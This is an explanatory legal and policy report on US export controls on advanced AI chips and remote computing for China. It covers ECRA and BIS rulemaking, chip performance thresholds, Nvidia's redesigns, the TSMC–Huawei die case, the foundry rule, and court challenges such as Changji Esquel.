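# US Export Controls on AI Chips and Cloud Computing for China: Legal Durability and Enforcement

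## How US export controls work and what counts as an advanced AI chip

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) out of China. Since November 2026 it has also restricted renting such chips to Chinese companies through data centers in other countries. Executive branch officials wrote almost all of these restrictions as rules under a 2018 statute, and they or their successors can suspend or reverse them. Congress is close to putting parts of the restrictions into law.

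The government's main reason for the controls is military. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, said that advanced AI models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons, and can make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate. These models need chips with very high processing power. BIS also pointed to China's domestic surveillance and its export of surveillance systems to other governments. Most of these claims concern what the models can do, not what anyone has done with them. Selling only to civilian buyers would not remove the military concern, because the Chinese government's policy of "military-civil fusion" merges civilian and military technology development.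 BIS cited that policy as a reason for the first chip controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

### From Congress to the exporter

The US controls exports of AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's defense policy bill. ECRA is one of several export statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* lists it beside the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons. ECRA mainly covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and AI chips are a clear example.

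The chapter of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) that contains ECRA directs the President to control exports and to rely on the Secretary of Commerce and other department heads to do so. The Secretary must keep a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can also require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. BIS does this work through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement ECRA. An exporter with a controlled item applies to BIS for a license, and other departments take part in the decision. Congress has banned license fees.

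This is a very broad grant. Congress did not name AI chips in it, and the aims it listed can conflict. One aim is to preserve American military superiority. Another is to keep American companies competitive in world markets, on the theory that technological leadership is itself a security interest. A government can cite the first aim to tighten the chip controls or the second to loosen them. In January 2025, BIS invoked ECRA to impose stricter checks on chip manufacturers. A year later, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS invoked the same sections of ECRA to make some sales to China easier, calling that step necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

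Congress told the executive to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary. But ECRA leaves exporters little room to sue, so judges will seldom review whether BIS met these conditions. ECRA also exempts BIS from the duty most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The January 2026 rule, for example, took effect on January 15, the day BIS published it. Many of the chip rules are "interim final rules", which take effect immediately and are open to comment only afterwards.

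The statute before ECRA, the Export Administration Act of 1979, had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse more than once, for the last time in August 2001. The EAR stayed in force because President George W. Bush declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce during an emergency, and each president after him renewed the declaration every year. When Congress repealed most of the old Act in 2018, the repeal clause in the U.S. Code described it as "continued in effect" under emergency powers. By then the rules had lasted seventeen years after their statute lapsed, which suggests that an executive rule can last a long time when every president wants to keep it. ECRA has no expiry date, so the controls no longer need a declared emergency to support them.

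### What a control attaches to

ECRA's definitions determine what BIS can regulate. An *item* is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop, produce or use something. *Exporting* an item means shipping or transmitting it out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person abroad. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, so a Malaysian company may need a U.S. license to transfer its servers to another Malaysian company. The definition of an item does not mention services, so lawyers dispute whether renting out a chip counts as an export.

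American jurisdiction also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so a chip could go straight from Taiwan to China. BIS controls such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For now, the rule covers nearly every advanced chip because it is extremely difficult to exceed the 2022 performance limits without American tools, as BIS noted in 2025.

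Where the US has jurisdiction, a license requirement can apply in three ways. The simplest is based on the item and its destination. BIS gives each controlled product a code on its Commerce Control List and specifies the countries for which that code needs a license. It sorts countries into groups, and the important one for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The chip rules name Macau separately because it is not in D:5.

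Controls can also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign persons and companies to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously, as BIS explained in December 2024. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list unless the President overrules it. BIS can also restrict buyers by category. Since November 2023 it has required licenses for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates, so chips going to a Beijing firm's Singapore subsidiary need a license too. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026 in which BIS restated this rule because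 companies had come to doubt it.

Finally, a control can depend on an item's end use. The 2022 rule, for instance, required a license for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owned it.

When an export requires a license, the chance of getting one depends on the license review policy, the stated standard by which BIS decides applications. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS will refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Under *case-by-case review*, it weighs each application without that presumption. The January 2026 rule kept the license requirement for chips to China and changed only the review policy, for chips up to a certain level of performance. BIS predicted that this would lead to 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they might succeed.

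A seller can look up what a chip is, but may not know what the buyer will do with it. Many controls on end users and end uses therefore depend on the seller's "knowledge", which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Not asking is a poor defense, because BIS publishes lists of "red flags" and a company that meets one must investigate. If the company cannot resolve the doubt, BIS tells it to ask for advice or apply for a license. One red flag, from 2023, concerned factories that make chips to other companies' designs. An order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory made it likely that a license was necessary, whatever the customer claimed about performance. By 2025 BIS had concluded that chips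 with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits and that some customers were misstating what their designs could do.

### What it takes to undo a control

The government can restrict a chip sale with several kinds of legal instrument, some much harder to undo than others. The table lists them from hardest to easiest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
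| Statute | Congress and the President | Everyone, including BIS | Another statute |
| Published rule | BIS | All exporters | Another published rule, usually without prior comment |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS | The company that receives it | Another letter |
| License decision | BIS, with other departments | One applicant, for stated transactions | A new decision, or suspension or revocation |
| Guidance | BIS | Nobody directly | A new statement |

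ECRA restricts the executive's discretion over some exports, but no comparable provision protects the chip controls, which rest only on the general powers. Where the Secretary of State has found that a country's government repeatedly supports terrorism, Commerce must require a license for items that could contribute significantly to the country's military potential or its ability to support terrorism. Congressional committees must be notified 30 days before any such license is issued. To withdraw the finding, the President must certify to Congress either that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or that the government has not supported terrorism for six months and promises not to do so in the future. ECRA also requires Commerce to deny applications for activities that would materially contribute to certain weapons, including nuclear explosives and missiles.

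"Is informed" letters get their name from a provision that lets BIS tell a company, "individually by specific notice", that it needs a license. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and competitors may learn of it only if the recipient discloses it. BIS can use a letter to quickly control a product that the published rules have missed, and can withdraw it just as quickly.

Guidance is weakest because it only interprets the rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and companies widely relied on this advice until the November 2026 rule made a large exception for AI chips. Guidance can still have legal consequences, though. In May 2025, BIS stated that supplying chips to a data center that trains AI models for Chinese companies could be a red flag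 for prohibited military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The text of the EAR stayed the same, but a seller who had read the statement would find it harder to deny awareness of a high probability of such uses.

The ranking also covers only formal steps. In the same month, the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months it stayed on the books but had no effect because of an instruction that does not appear in the table.

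### Which chips count

Advanced AI chips are listed on the Commerce Control List under 3A090. Computers and components that contain such chips are covered by 4A090, so a seller cannot avoid the control by putting the chip in a server. Related entries ending in ".z" cover other kinds of products that contain these chips. BIS gave 3A090 its present structure in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The thresholds below are from BIS's February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*.

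| Paragraph | Total processing performance | | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | | any |
| | 1,600 or more | and | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | and | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | and | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Paragraphs a and b do not cover chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers, which excludes most video game chips.

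Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's raw arithmetic. AI models consist largely of one operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

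Take the H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but with an asterisk. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the multiplications by zero, and the footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the speed is half as great without it. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, with no skipping. Lockwood, who keeps a technical reference on these chips, puts it at 989.4 trillion operations, or 494.7 trillion multiply-and-add steps. So

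TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

The H100's score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A seller can't lower the score by quoting the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, because the H100 processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers but each operation counts for half as much. If the scores for different number sizes differ, BIS uses the highest.

Calculating TPP from dense rather than sparse speed affects which chips can get case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, which requires a TPP under 21,000. The H100 qualifies on this measure with a TPP of 15,830, but its score would be about 31,660 if calculated from the advertised sparse speed.

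Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the H100's area as 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,830 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. This second measure is meant to stop manufacturers from selling a powerful chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, and a customer could buy four. But each quarter's density would still be 19.4, far above 5.92, so paragraph a would still cover it. Nvidia would have to cut the design into tenths, at about 1,583 each, to get below the floor of 1,600. Enlarging the chip to lower its density would be expensive, because BIS counts only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors, so adding older silicon wouldn't help.

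TPP is a theoretical peak that BIS takes from the manufacturer's claims, and it does not account for memory, which often limits how fast a model runs in practice. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so the two chips have the same TPP although the H200 is the better product. The January 2026 rule partly addresses both problems by adding a limit on memory bandwidth and requiring an independent American laboratory to check the specifications before export.

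BIS adds the TPP scores of a group of chips to get their aggregate TPP. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold for this total at 12 million. One H100 has a TPP of 15,830, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA repeats from the news site TechCrunch.

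## The October 2022 chip controls and their later revisions

The US government first limited AI chip sales to China through private letters. In late August 2022, it notified Nvidia and AMD that certain chips would need a license for China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS released general rules on October 7, 2022, which took effect in stages, beginning that day with chipmaking equipment and ending on October 21 with the chips themselves. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) predicted "total chaos for a while".

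### What the 2022 rule restricted

The new entry for chips, 3A090, originally covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's processing power, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, had to be 4,800 or more. It also had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This link speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link speed is exactly 600. It only just met both conditions, so BIS probably chose the limits to cover it.

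Exporting chips above the limits to China required a license, and BIS would presume denial for most applications. It expected 1,600 more applications a year. BIS imposed the controls unilaterally but said it would switch to multilateral controls if one of the international export control groups adopted them.

Under the supercomputer end-use control, an exporter needed a license to send certain chips, computers and related items to China if it knew they would go into a supercomputer there or be used to build, run or repair one. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

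BIS also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a license before shipping or servicing equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the equipment was wholly foreign and otherwise outside American jurisdiction.

The foreign direct product rule for chips extended the controls to manufacturing in Taiwan. It applies to a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits when someone in the transaction knows that it is going to China. The chip must also either be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant where a major piece of equipment is such a product. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so the chips it makes for Nvidia meet the second test. BIS wrote a broader version, which also covers less powerful foreign-made items, for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing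 centers.

These restrictions draw on different parts of ECRA.

| Restriction | Power in ECRA |
|---|---|
| Chips and computers sent to China | Section 1754: list controlled items and require licenses |
| Items for Chinese supercomputers | Section 1754: list end uses that threaten national security |
| Foreign-made chips sent to China | Section 1753: regulate items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" |
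| Americans' support for Chinese chip factories | Section 1753(a)(2): regulate Americans' activities related to certain weapons and to foreign military intelligence |

In 2022 BIS cited a specific power only for the limits on Americans. It cited ECRA as a whole for the other controls, so the table uses the sections that BIS named as its authority in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).

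The chip and supercomputer controls have the firmest legal basis, because Congress told the Commerce Department to keep lists of these kinds. The foreign direct product rule is less certain, because it depends on whether a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan is subject to American jurisdiction. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), BIS argued that ECRA's underlying purpose includes restricting the products of American technology, citing section 1752, which calls for restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. This reading is reasonable, but section 1752 states policy and grants no power of its own.

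The limits on Americans are the hardest to defend legally. They rest on section 1753(a)(2), which covers nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and the like, and does not mention chips. BIS reasoned that advanced chips can contribute to such weapons, and that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell which ones will. It therefore required a license even when the American involved could not determine the end use. After a commenter questioned this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) conceded that some of the restricted work may have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. It said that Americans who believe this about their own work can explain why in the license application. A judge might doubt that Congress meant to allow this, but it is unclear whether anyone could bring the question to court.

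BIS issued the equipment controls under ECRA's general exemption from public notice and comment, which was the fastest procedure available. Section 1758 of ECRA provides a separate process for controlling new technologies, but it requires notice and comment, and BIS said the equipment controls were too urgent for that.

### Nvidia's redesigns

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the control by making it fail one. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It followed with the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400. Both chips kept all the processing power that BIS measured.

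BIS closed this gap with its October 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those above them. It dropped the link speed condition, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls, and added the performance density test. It also replaced the 2022 measure of computing power with TPP, because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry.

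The table shows how Nvidia's chips fared under each version.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
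| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just below the new limits. Its TPP is 32 points under the threshold for one of the two tests in 3A090.b, and its performance density is 2.9, below the other test's minimum of 3.2. To meet these limits, Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic performance by about 85%. But it restored the full link speed, which the rule no longer restricted, and fitted more and faster memory than the H100 has. Because TPP doesn't measure memory, the H20 was much better at generating text with a trained model than its TPP suggests.

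The 2023 rule also began to require licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. To make smuggling through third countries harder, BIS extended the license requirement to many other countries, though it would presume approval for most buyers there. For the weaker chips in 3A090.b, a seller could instead notify BIS of a planned sale to China and go ahead if BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

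### The memory controls of December 2024

In December 2024 BIS turned to the parts and tools that China needs to make its own AI chips. It added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 because Chinese AI chips depended on imports of it. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of memory area, and every type then in production exceeded it. BIS measured speed per unit of area so that buyers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller memory chips. It had adopted performance density a year earlier for the same reason.

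This control applies to memory sold separately. When the memory is packaged with a processor, whether the product needs a license depends on the processor's classification. The H20, including its memory, therefore remained legal to sell until BIS stopped sales with a letter in April 2025. The government reversed that decision within months.

The 2024 rule also fixed a definition that memory manufacturers could design around. BIS had defined advanced memory as memory with circuits spaced 18 nanometers or less apart. Manufacturers could use more compact cells or stack them in layers to store much more data in the same area without reaching that limit. BIS changed the test to the size of each memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimeter.

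Another part of the rule extended American jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment, a subject Congress has since taken up in the proposed MATCH Act. Equipment from outside the United States could now fall under the EAR because it contained a single chip made with American tools. BIS considered these tools so common that it told sellers to presume any chip was made with them. It exempted exports from certain countries that have the authority to control the same equipment themselves.

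### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

While BIS was revising its limits, a large quantity of advanced silicon went to China in a way unrelated to where those limits were set. In the fall of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made its die, the silicon that does the computing. Huawei had been on the Entity List for years, and TSMC could not lawfully make such dies for it without a license.

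TechSpot, citing two unnamed Reuters sources, reported that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer still free to use TSMC, and that Sophgo placed the order. Sophgo denied passing chips to Huawei and said it had submitted a detailed report on the matter, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC suspended its shipments to Sophgo after the discovery.

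The amounts are uncertain but large. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* puts the figure at nearly three million. Both figures are second-hand. The evidence that Huawei kept using TSMC-made dies is stronger. In October 2025, about a year after TSMC cut Sophgo off, TechInsights found them in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). If these dies came from the same orders, Huawei was using a stockpile that later rules could not recover.

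The Commerce Department investigated TSMC, and in April 2025 Reuters reported that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle, though it was unclear how or when the case would end (Cao, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, 2025). The maximum fine is twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply sales of at least $500 million. It would also far exceed the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). At a hearing in February 2025, Kessler, then the nominee to lead BIS, called the reports about TSMC and Huawei "a huge concern".

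BIS already had the jurisdiction to prevent this, because the foreign direct product rules covered dies for Huawei if TSMC knew or had reason to know where they were going. But a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may know little about its customer's plans. Its contract may forbid it to analyze the design file, and BIS acknowledged that even with the file, it can be hard to tell how powerful a chip will be. The customer may also have another company package the dies, combining several into a product that exceeds the limits.

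### The foundry rule

In a January 2025 rule, BIS stopped relying on what the foundry knew. A foundry must presume that any processor die made with 16/14-nanometer or newer technology, roughly the last decade's, falls under 3A090.a and needs a license. It can overcome the presumption in two main ways.

One way is to show that a trusted company designed the chip. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could also temporarily count as "authorized" if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry must report this information to BIS every quarter. It also completes a questionnaire on each such customer, covering matters such as whether anyone in the deal appears to be overpaying.

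The other way is to show that the finished product has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip, initially fewer than 30 billion. The count has to come from the foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China, or from an approved packaging company. BIS approved 24 of these companies at the start, including TSMC despite the investigation.

Sophgo could not have used the first route, because companies headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorized designers. To get its dies made without a license, it would have needed a trusted company to package them and vouch for the transistor count. BIS closed that route too by adding Sophgo to the Entity List the same month.

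BIS had imposed similar requirements before. The 2022 limits on Americans applied even when those Americans could not determine the end use, and some companies called this an unprecedented shift of the burden onto them. BIS replied that for about 19 years it had required a license when an exporter knew that an item was for a rocket or drone in certain countries but could not determine its range. The foundry rule goes further because its presumption covers ordinary commercial products, so even a phone processor needs a license unless the foundry can rebut the presumption.

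The scheme therefore depends on how quickly BIS can approve honest companies. After April 13, 2026, a designer was to have authorized status only if it had applied for full approval, and was to lose that status 180 days after applying. On April 7, BIS moved the date to December 31, 2026. It said companies needed more time to apply and it needed more time to process the applications, and it expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers. BIS had written the foundry rule to work with the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had not enforced since May 2025. The extension shows that BIS still meant to keep the foundry rule without that requirement.

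### What BIS gains from speed, and what it costs

BIS's main argument for acting without warning is that buyers would stock up before a rule took effect. It told companies that had asked for more time that, with six months' notice of the 2022 rule, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled supercomputer parts and acquired key chipmaking tools. The argument is convincing for a new control but less so for the revisions. Nvidia was offering the A800 about a month after the first rule, and BIS took a year to control it. The H20 then stayed on sale for more than a year. ECRA did not require public comment before a rule, so waiting for comments did not cause these delays. BIS spent much of the first year working with its industry advisers on a better measure of performance, which it would have needed to do under any procedure.

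In their comments on the 2022 rule, companies described problems caused by the hurry. One wrote that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. Another said that when it spoke to BIS soon after publication, staff were not ready to explain the rule. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but rewrote much of it. In one reply, BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the link speed condition, even though the new text had removed it. In December 2024, BIS was still working through the comments on its 2023 rules when it issued the next set of changes.

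A chip takes years to design, so a company that designs one to fit the current limits may not be able to sell it for long. BIS partly intended this in Nvidia's case, to discourage chips built to sit just under a threshold, but manufacturers with no such plans face the same uncertainty. Many commenters warned that foreign companies would respond by designing American content out of their products. That would be a greater danger to BIS than some lost sales, because its power over a chip made in Taiwan depends on the American technology used to make it. BIS responded to the concern by requiring sellers to state a controlled chip's classification on the invoice, so that foreign buyers could tell more easily what they had.

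## Challenging export controls in court: the Changji Esquel case

Companies that objected to the chip rules could say so in comments to BIS, but they could do little in court. None appears to have sued to overturn a chip rule. The courier company FedEx and the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel challenged BIS's powers under ECRA in cases that did not concern the chip rules, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against both in July 2022.

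### What ECRA's exemption removes

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 requires most federal agencies to take comments before making a rule. It also lets anyone a rule harms ask a judge to strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored evidence or did not explain its reasoning. Congress exempted BIS from these provisions in section 1762 of ECRA, which is section 4821 in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024). That section excludes "the functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its entire chapter on judicial review.

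The bar on judicial review matters more than the freedom to skip public comment, because it protects the substance of the rules. A chip company can't sue under the APA on the grounds that the TPP limit of 4,800 is unreasonable or that BIS underestimated the lost sales. The main exception is for civil fines, which BIS can't impose without first offering a formal hearing.

Congress carried the exemption over from the Export Administration Act of 1979. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, described that Act as the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department from APA review.

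The Pentagon's list of companies that it says aid China's military has no such exemption, so companies can challenge their listing under the APA. The phone maker Xiaomi got off the list in 2021 by suing. The Indian Express' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* reports that the memory chip maker CXMT sued too in 2026, calling its listing "arbitrary" and unsupported by evidence. Being on the Pentagon's list mainly hurts a company's government contracts and reputation. Being on the Entity List can do more harm by cutting off a company's access to American technology altogether, yet the company cannot get ordinary review of that decision.

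Judges often accept the government's national security claims, even in cases outside ECRA. In September 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the AI company Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

### The company's argument

Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government has found that China imprisons Uyghurs and other minorities and forces them to work. In July 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List over human rights abuses, and accused Changji of using forced labor. The company denied this and petitioned for removal without success. In 2021 Changji and its parent company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the listing during the case. A district judge refused, and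 they appealed.

As the D.C. Circuit described it in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the plaintiffs' argument rested on the text of ECRA. Under section 1754(a)(2), Commerce must list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy set forth in" section 1752(2)(A). That paragraph covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and the disruption of critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a later paragraph, 1752(2)(D). The plaintiffs argued that Congress could have cited that paragraph as well if it had wanted human rights abusers on the list.

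This is a reasonable argument, and Congress gave it some support. Both houses had passed versions of a bill that would add serious human rights abuses to paragraph (A). The company argued that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had the power. The court answered that the bill would settle the dispute and would require Commerce to list abusers, whereas existing law only allowed it to do so. In any case, a bill that had not been enacted could not change the meaning of existing law.

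### Why the company lost

Without the APA, Changji had to rely on a much older kind of lawsuit. In an *ultra vires* claim (Latin for "beyond the powers"), a plaintiff asks a court to stop an official who is acting without legal authority. The plaintiff must establish three things:

1. Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
2. No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

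Congress barred only APA review of BIS's actions, so the third requirement is the hard one to meet. The agency's error must be so extreme that the agency was, in effect, acting outside its jurisdiction, and an ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a unanimous panel, found that Commerce had not violated any prohibition. Section 1754(a)(16) lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" ECRA, unless other law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated policies, so listing abusers helps carry out ECRA. Section 1754(a)(2) requires Commerce to list certain threats but does not forbid it from listing anyone else. Changji's lawyers had conceded at oral argument that Commerce could probably keep a separate list of human rights abusers, which greatly weakened the claim that Congress had forbidden this one.

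The company also invoked several standard rules of interpretation, including that when Congress mentions some things it means to exclude others, and that a specific provision prevails over a general one. Katsas accepted that such rules can settle close cases, but a prohibition that can be found only by applying them is not a clear one. The panel also owed the executive extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

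Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation. The EAR allow a listing only when there is reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that a company is acting against American interests. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could ever support an *ultra vires* claim, and declined to examine the evidence in any event. This could matter a good deal for chips, because license review policies, TPP limits and exemptions are all in BIS's own regulations. A company that thinks BIS has misapplied one of them probably has no remedy in court.

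The court decided only that Changji was unlikely to succeed, because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit went further and upheld the dismissal of FedEx's suit. BIS had accused FedEx of helping to ship aircraft parts to listed organizations in France and Pakistan on 53 occasions, because FedEx's screening software caught a recipient only when the name matched the Entity List exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued over BIS's practice of penalizing companies for aiding violations they did not know about. It argued that because Congress had withdrawn only APA review, courts should apply a more ordinary standard to other claims. The judges replied that this would restore the review Congress had removed.

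### What an *ultra vires* claim could still reach

A challenger needs a clear command in ECRA that BIS has violated, and ECRA contains few of them. The best candidate is the ban on license fees. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the ban is the kind of clear command that FedEx and Changji could not point to, and that many companies could sue over the payments Nvidia makes for its China licenses. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The claim would challenge the payment, not the license requirement, so it would not help a company that objects to needing a license.

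ECRA's other limits are softer, since its instructions to weigh economic effects and to use controls only as far as necessary are statements of policy. Even the 2022 limits on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories look fairly safe under this test. The weapons provision behind them does not prohibit controls on other activities, and the government could justify those controls under the same catch-all provision that defeated Changji's challenge.

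Challengers have somewhat stronger arguments against the foreign direct product rule, because Congress limited ECRA to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter (2026) argues in *Out of Control* that these words do not create jurisdiction over goods that previously had no connection to the United States. Courts also try to read statutes consistently with international law, which restricts a country's power to regulate foreigners abroad. Teter mainly criticizes the version of the rule for certain companies on the Entity List, which can cover a European car or an old laptop merely because a chip inside was made with American equipment. The version for advanced chips is easier to justify on security grounds because it covers only products that BIS has specifically identified as sensitive.

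Teter still thinks such a lawsuit would probably fail, and the reasoning in *Changji Esquel* suggests why. Reading a statute in line with international law is another way to resolve ambiguity, and an *ultra vires* plaintiff cannot win if the statute is ambiguous.

### Constitutional claims and free speech

ECRA's exemption does not mention the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though Congress had left dismissals to the agency's director. The Court said that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar such claims. Dong argues that the same principle still allows constitutional claims against BIS.

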